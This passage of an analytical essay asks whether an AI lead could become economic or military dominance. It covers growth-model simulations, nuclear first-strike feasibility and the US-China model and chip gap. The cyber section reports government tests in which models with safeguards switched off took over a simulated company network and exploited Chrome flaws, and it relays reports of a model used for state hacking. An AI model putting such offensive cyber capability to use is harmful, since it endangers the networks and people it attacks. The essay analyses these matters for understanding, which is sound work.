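$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Sytsma sets *α*, capital's share of income, at 0.3. If hardware is scarce, only the AI labour that the hardware can run counts towards income. Three equations then give the speed at which the gaps change:

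$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each *λ* is the effect of a gap on itself. A negative value means that the gap closes as the follower imitates the leader, and a positive value means that it widens. The other terms connect the gaps: *β* is how much AI improves through use, *ρ* is how much better AI increases its use, *τ* is how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment, and *μ* is how much extra income goes into hardware. (*λ* and *β* have different meanings here from those in the equation for AI research.)

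Capital adjusts either immediately or gradually, through saving. Gradual adjustment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it if the other gaps are widening. The other gaps can widen in three ways.

**Self-improving AI.** If *λₓ* is positive, a technology lead widens on its own. With *λₓ* at 0.25 and no other feedback, a 30% lead would grow to a 24-fold lead after ten years and a hundredfold lead in the twelfth year. With *λₓ* at −0.14, the same lead would shrink to 14% within five years.

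Learning from deployment can widen the technology and deployment gaps even if both would close on their own. This happens when *βρ* is larger than *λₓλ_z*. If the technology gap closes at 15% a year and the deployment gap at 20%, *λₓλ_z* is 0.03, so *β* and *ρ* of 0.2 each, with a product of 0.04, would be enough. This feedback loop works only while the leader has spare hardware.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, run more AI, learn from its use and earn still more. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps widen when *βμ* exceeds *λₓ*(*λ_h* + *μ*). If the technology gap closes at 15% a year, the hardware gap at 20%, and *μ* is 0.05, *β* must be above 0.45 for the gaps to widen. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the poorer bloc can't afford to keep up.

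### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with 500 for each combination of head start and speed of capital adjustment. Each run used values drawn at random from wide ranges. The range for *μ*, for instance, extends from a few tenths of a percent of world output, roughly today's spending on cloud computing, to a wartime mobilisation of 10% of output.

| Head start | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
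|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In every combination, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning that the blocs moved back towards parity. A longer head start hardly changed this share but made extreme gaps more common. The remaining 28% or so of all runs were in a diverging regime but did not reach a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years, well short of dominance.

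To become a hundred times richer than a rival in 20 years, a bloc has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. Of the 2,024 runs in which this happened, 96% had a positive *λₓ*. Another 80 runs reached the hundredfold gap through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through learning from deployment, since deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. Sytsma's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

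Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced compute with measures against the leader's supply chains and hardware construction. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Follower's policy | Hundredfold gap averted, self-improving AI | Hundredfold gap averted, other runs |
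|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked better against self-improving AI when the follower began earlier, but even then it prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. It delayed the rest by an average of 1.3 years. The test covers a follower restricting a leader, so it does not measure what American export controls achieve while the United States is ahead.

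### How much the assumptions decide

The shares in these tables depend on the range Sytsma chose for *λₓ*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that in about 62% of the runs a technology lead widens itself by assumption. About 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the rest. The overall figure of about 51% is the weighted average of these two results. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of a self-widening technology lead would get about 20% from the same model.

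No historical evidence supports the upper end of that range. Sytsma derived it from Forethought's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, assuming that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after followers imitate the leader. Another weakness is that the derivation doesn't match the model. If the leader's software improves four times as fast as the follower's, the logarithmic gap between them grows by a constant amount each year, but in the model that amount increases as the gap widens. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and above that level the model's gap grows faster.

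The policy results are just as sensitive. Strong denial lowers *λₓ* by only 0.06, so a run in the middle of the explosive range would fall from 0.25 to 0.19 and remain explosive. A harsher policy would prevent more hundredfold gaps. The 92.8% success rate in the other cases comes from only about 80 runs, which had the weakest feedback.

Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out trade between the blocs, third countries allying against the leader, and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. The model also keeps the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would in some cases stabilize at a large size instead of growing without limit. The model is more useful for showing which feedbacks to watch than for estimating how likely dominance is.

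### When people are still needed

The main model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between AI and human labour. The formula for the effect of additional AI labour is:

$$s_A = \frac{(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}{1 + (\eta a)^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *ηa* is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, and *s_A* is the percentage rise in effective labour from 1% more AI labour. If *σ* = 2 and there is as much AI labour as human labour, 10% more AI labour adds 5% to effective labour. When there is a hundred times as much, it adds about 9%. A lead in deployment is therefore worth less than in the main model while humans still contribute much of the effective labour, but the gap shrinks as AI's share grows. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes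 the timing and size of a decisive economic advantage but does not rule it out.

This holds only if *σ* is above 1. Below 1, people remain essential, and additional AI labour is worth less the more of it there is. If *σ* is 0.5, going from as much AI labour as human labour to an unlimited amount only doubles effective labour. In that case, deploying more AI can't sustain an ever-growing lead, but a lead in technology still can, because Sytsma assumes technology makes all labour more productive, including human labour. Much of the dispute is over whether better software would do that for nurses and electricians.

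Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the elasticity between the tasks in an economy at 0.3. Tasks are then "weak links", and the scarcest ones limit total output. If AI does some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *s* is the share of national output that currently pays for those tasks. Software accounts for about 2%. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that cognitive work, the kind a person can do remotely on a computer, accounts for about a third.

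| Elasticity between tasks, *σ* | Output with infinitely productive software | Output with infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |

By the same formula, a hundredfold gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would require AI to take over all but about 0.002% of the economy. At 0.75, taking over 78% would be enough. The formula understates the gains because people whose work AI took over could move to the remaining tasks. Still, it shows why economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can disagree so widely about growth.

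Jones and Tonetti also modelled growth over time, with AI automating the production of both goods and ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income in the model doesn't become infinite until around 2060. The explosion comes when AI takes over the last weak links. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

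These dates depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how much work machines had taken over in the past. Its estimates imply that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that figure falls to 0.1 points. A history of gradual automation may also be a poor guide to AGI, which could learn many tasks at once.

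### Physical work, adoption and growth so far

Some weak links are physical. Moravec's paradox is that many everyday movements are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which people keep working even with unlimited compute if at least one essential physical task remains infinitely expensive to automate. Electricity is a more immediate constraint, and the IMF (2026) warned that shortages could delay the spread of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the last weak link. If AI does 99% of the work but people must verify the results, output is limited by the time they have to do so.

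Money can relieve some of these constraints. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more compute and data collection. That helps with power stations and data centres, though these take time to build. It helps less where customers want a person or where the limit is physical. The economist Benjamin Jones pointed out in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that traffic would still slow a city full of self-driving cars. Jones was disputing Davidson's earlier forecast that growth could reach 30% a year this century, but accepted that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth".

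History gives little sign of such growth. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, including during electrification and the spread of the computer. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones nonetheless thinks AI could well raise growth, with the largest gains coming late.

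Forecasts of AI's economic effect in its first decade of wide use are modest compared with Davidson's argument or RAND's model. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 1% and 7%. Both forecasts predate the most capable AI agents, so they may be too low, but a country would need much faster growth than either implies to leave its rivals behind.

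Even an increase in measured productivity would not necessarily show that AI had made the wider economy more efficient. RAND notes that output per hour can rise because workers are more skilled, they have more equipment, or the economy uses both more efficiently. A boom in data-centre construction could therefore raise the figure before AI had improved efficiency in other industries.

Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), also gives a much smaller typical effect than a hundredfold gap. It compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which autonomous agents can replace workers. The agents added a median of 2.6 percentage points to annual growth up to 2045, and an average of 3.8 because a few runs were extreme. An extra 2.6 points a year for 20 years makes an economy about 1.7 times as large as it would otherwise be. The study compared two futures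 for one economy, but a country that used agents while its rival used only tools might gain a similar advantage.

Using AI may matter more than inventing it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, expects labour markets, public finances and social readiness to help decide who benefits, so the countries with the best models may not gain the most.

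On the podcast ChinaTalk, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that great powers have gained their advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy. Ding thinks China is worse at this than at innovation. Sytsma's summary gives nearly the opposite view of China's prospects, citing its record of deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale. If Sytsma is right, China could gain an economic advantage without having the best models.

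## Would a lead in AI become military dominance?

A lead in AI could bring military power sooner than economic dominance, because a state doesn't have to outgrow its rivals to beat them. It would need to deploy better weapons, or software that disabled its rivals' weapons, before those rivals caught up. That might be enough against most countries, but against one with nuclear weapons the leader would also have to prevent retaliation, which is much harder.

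### The claim and its precedents

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would speed up all military research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would turn their designs into millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He expects a lead of about two years to bring complete dominance, including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them.

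In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more cautious and distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would end deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. It might come from sensors that could detect submarines throughout the ocean, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a defense system that could stop every missile fired in retaliation.

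Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Guided weapons and better sensors helped the coalition greatly, but it already had them in large numbers, whereas a state with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition only drove it out of Kuwait, leaving its government in power.

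Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spanish victory owed much to smallpox and thousands of local allies, so it is weak evidence of what technology can do by itself. The comparison is also limited because the Aztecs had no way to hurt Spain.

Aschenbrenner illustrates missile defence with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three warheads would still have got through at that rate.

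### What a disarming first strike requires

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. To remove this capability, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the country's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and missile silos, or stop them from firing, and then shoot down any weapons the surviving forces launch. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, meaning they would fire as soon as their sensors detected an attack. The attacker therefore has to strike extremely quickly or disable the sensors.

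Even very reliable weapons can fail at this, because there are so many targets. If the attacker destroys each target with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, its chance of destroying all *n* of them is $p^n$:

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 50 targets | All of 200 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
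| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

In practice, failures would often occur together. A single flaw in the targeting software might leave dozens of launchers intact, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the real attack to find the flaw.

Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, while underwater drones worked with satellites to keep constant watch across the ocean. But most of these drones can't operate for long, and many of the sensors would have to be in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also play recordings of submarines through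 underwater loudspeakers as decoys. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to find every submarine.

Much faster research could change this. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. When the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would be at the level it would otherwise have reached fifty years after that submarine retired. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any progress in hiding submarines.

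Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding these, because satellites already collect more data than human analysts can examine. Narrowing the search also means an attacker needs fewer warheads, since it would otherwise have to bombard every area where a launcher might be. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that an attacker that knew only roughly where submarines were would similarly have to use warheads on large areas of ocean, and China has only about 600 warheads.

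An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to do this, but also the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically. Hacking might therefore delay a response without preventing it. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, which might start a war.

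Missile defence would also be difficult, even with AI. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in under 30 minutes, travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on them, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. According to Winter-Levy, a system that the United States is considering might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still protect only against an arsenal the size of North Korea's. A shield that stopped 95% of the 200 warheads on one submarine would let ten through.

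### Fearon's case for deterrence and Pimpale's reply

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that these obstacles would remain even with superintelligence. A state could escape nuclear deterrence only through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Both would depend on thousands of uncertain steps working together, and nobody could test either under real conditions. An AI might estimate the chance of success, but its owners would have no good way to check the estimate.

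Fearon also expects the weaker side to adapt, even without advanced AI of its own. It could cut command systems off from outside networks, choose its plans at random so that no computer could predict them, or keep missile submarines in large lakes. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences would not stop.

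Fearon concludes that wealth and better conventional weapons would not let a country that led in AI conquer a nuclear rival. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a conflict between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can win. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has not stopped its nuclear programme, and an invasion would be extremely dangerous.

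Fearon's best point is the one about testing, because it applies however capable the AI is. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe an AI that reported, with 100% confidence, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A long record of correct predictions in other fields might make leaders trust the system more, but it would not show that the system was right about the weapons' locations.

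AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could become a "fog of war machine", improving deception enough to preserve deterrence.

The best reply to Fearon comes from Pimpale, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, who argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because of cost, not physics. Satellites with radar and lasers could search the oceans, underwater drones could track the submarines they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop surviving missiles. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken leaders' moral reluctance to attack. If AI did most of the engineering, a leading state could afford all of these projects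 at once.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins the race. If AI reduced the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side that builds interceptors would win.

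That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks demanding on Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. Cheaper components would help. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth a few thousand. But to bring such prices down, suppliers would have to automate as thoroughly as the rocket companies.

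Cheap engineering would also help an attacker more against some defences than others. A rival that built more silos to protect itself could be outspent. But netting, decoys and a few smuggled bombs cost little, and they have to save only a few warheads to make an attack disastrous for the attacker.

Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because the countermeasures it relies on all take time. Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff could change the conclusion. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Cold War, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The Navy never became good enough at this for a disarming strike. But a country leading in AI also needs time to launch satellites and build interceptors, which rivals would see, and its armed forces need time to learn to use them.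 Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

A country that leads in AI could also cause a war without being able to win one. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage argue that a state may attack first if it believes it is about to lose its deterrent, even if that belief is wrong. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but finds it more plausible that mutual fear of one would turn a crisis into a war.

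### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that writers on superintelligence regularly draw on the early nuclear age. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, so the period is a useful test of how much power a technological monopoly brings.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, which was already close to defeat, but it achieved much less against the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on an airlift to supply the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly may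 have discouraged Stalin from shooting at the aircraft or invading western Europe, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet exhaustion after the war.

These limits existed partly because the arsenal was small. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures its government later declassified. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to force a surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into western Europe.

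The United States under Truman also chose not to use its nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise.

The monopoly ended earlier than Washington expected. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

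An advocate of the race argument can reply that superintelligence would be a broader advantage than the bomb, because it would also design aircraft, run factories and improve military intelligence. That might remove the shortage of weapons, but it would not remove the reluctance to kill millions of people or the uncertainty about how long the monopoly would last. The leader in AI would also face more dangerous rivals than the United States did in 1948, because Russia and China have nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not yet have any.

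### Wars below the nuclear threshold

Subnuclear dominance is a more plausible result of a lead in AI. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally would have little protection against a state whose weapons were decades ahead. Fearon accepts that early users of advanced AI could win wars against such countries, and sometimes take less important territory from nuclear powers. Drones, for instance, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon's most worrying example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps missiles find American ships and bases early in the fighting.

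Fearon expects that AI would favour defence on land once both sides had similar systems, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. The state that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient might gain the most militarily. That would take factories and political decisions as well as good models.

### Cyber operations

Software weapons avoid many of these delays, because a state can copy them immediately and doesn't need factories to produce them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2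 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an important Windows security feature was off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But many real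 company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some of them unaided. Neither finding is much evidence about a nuclear command network, which is among the best-protected systems a state has.

At least one government is reportedly using such a model for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos for this purpose, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the agency had used it in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.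 Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* adds that Anthropic had held Mythos back from public release because of its hacking ability and offered it to selected institutions for defence.

The same ability helps defenders find their own weaknesses first. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But defenders must still repair each flaw, and an attacker may need only one that they have missed. Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours, and to take systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. Attackers therefore probably benefit most at first, when a powerful model is new and few defenders have it. Well-run organisations could later gain the advantage if they used similar models to check and repair their systems continuously.

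The attacker's advantage may not last long. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best ones. AISI says the gap was six to ten months in 2025 and warns that open models may take longer to match the most recent advances. But a state could use a short lead to break into many networks and keep its access for later.

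Such access probably would not decide a war. Fearon notes that neither side could be sure its own systems were clean, which might make both more reluctant to attack. If only one side could secure its systems and disable the other's communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least until the other side repaired the damage. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers whom Western governments identified as Russian disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine switched to other links, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. AI could make such attacks much broader, but an army would still have to win on the ground before the other side restored its communications.

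## How far behind is China, and could a lead over it last?

Most estimates from late 2026 put China's best AI models six to nine months behind America's, and its best AI chips three to four years behind. Whether the American lead would last through a fast takeoff depends on how quickly Chinese labs could copy American discoveries and how long advanced chips stayed scarce in China.

### The gap in models

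American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this comparison understates the lead because it uses public release dates, and OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It adds about two months to the gap. The writer Dan Wang puts the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the possible gap at up to nine.

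The size of the gap varies widely between tasks. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of how well models build web pages, but it solved only about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems on which some American models score close to 90%. British and American government testers also tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models, with their safeguards off, took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

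thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the model about six months behind overall, and thezvi suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The gap was shorter than for earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". If other American labs have sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, six months in 2026 bring about as much progress as a year did before.

### The gap in chips and data centres

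Researchers compare stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100.

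In November 2026 Epoch AI also studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the site could use, and from that estimated its chips at 81,000 H100-equivalents (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

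| Measure | American | Chinese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 (Nvidia, Huawei) | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 4 |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |
| Large data centre (Colossus 2, Horinger), in H100-equivalents | about 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Data-centre capacity in operation | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |

The figures for data-centre capacity come from Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). It also reports that China has about 50 gigawatts more under construction or announced and builds a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. China is therefore short of chips, not power or buildings. Its chips also use power less efficiently. Xataka cites an estimate that a Chinese site would have only 40% of the computing power of an American site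 with the same electricity supply.

Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models than at training them. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to the public on Huawei hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* cites DeepSeek's own figures, by which each Huawei chip earns about 37% as much per hour as a chip from an unnamed competitor.

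TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and explains why Huawei's chip performs so well with only 17% of Blackwell's computing speed. How fast a model writes text depends mainly on how fast the chip can read from memory, and Huawei's chip has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth. Processing a long prompt depends more on computing speed, and Huawei's chip is about three times slower at it. Training new models also depends on computing speed. An automated AI researcher is a running model, so Huawei's chips could support part of a Chinese AI workforce, but that workforce would also need to train models to test its ideas.

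### Why both gaps can be real

The two gaps measure different things. The chip gap is the time since Nvidia first sold an equally fast chip. A lab with slower chips can partly compensate by using more of them. Huawei links 384 chips in a single system, while Nvidia links 72. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls hinder a whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one good model, but it will then have fewer left for experiments, other labs and serving customers.

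Capability also rises slowly with compute, because each further step takes several times as much as the last. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. As ChinaTalk relates, IFP worked out from past trends that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If that holds at other ratios, the lead in months is:

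$$L \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

where *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Doubling the American advantage from 16 to 32 would lengthen the lead only from 13 months to about 16. The 3.25 months also depend on the pace of progress. If the whole field moved twice as fast, the same ratio would give a lead of half as many months, though the leader's models would be just as far ahead in capability.

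IFP predicts a lead of 13 months but observes one of roughly 6.5, and attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. There is little evidence for this explanation, and the predicted lead depends heavily on the ratio *R*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at 9 between the two countries, but at only about 3.5 between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. By IFP's rule, a ratio of 9 gives a lead of about ten months, and 3.5 gives about six. Six months is close to the observed lead, so if the lower ratio is the right one to use, there is almost no difference to attribute to distillation. Still, several Chinese companies have put great effort into distilling American models, which suggests that they find it valuable.

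### How a lead leaks away

ChinaTalk compares the advantage a follower gets from the leader's leaked knowledge to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. In RAND's model of economic advantage, such leaks help determine whether a technology gap closes or widens. Distillation is only one kind of leak, and some kinds would help the follower much more than others if the leader kept its best models to itself and improved them every few weeks.

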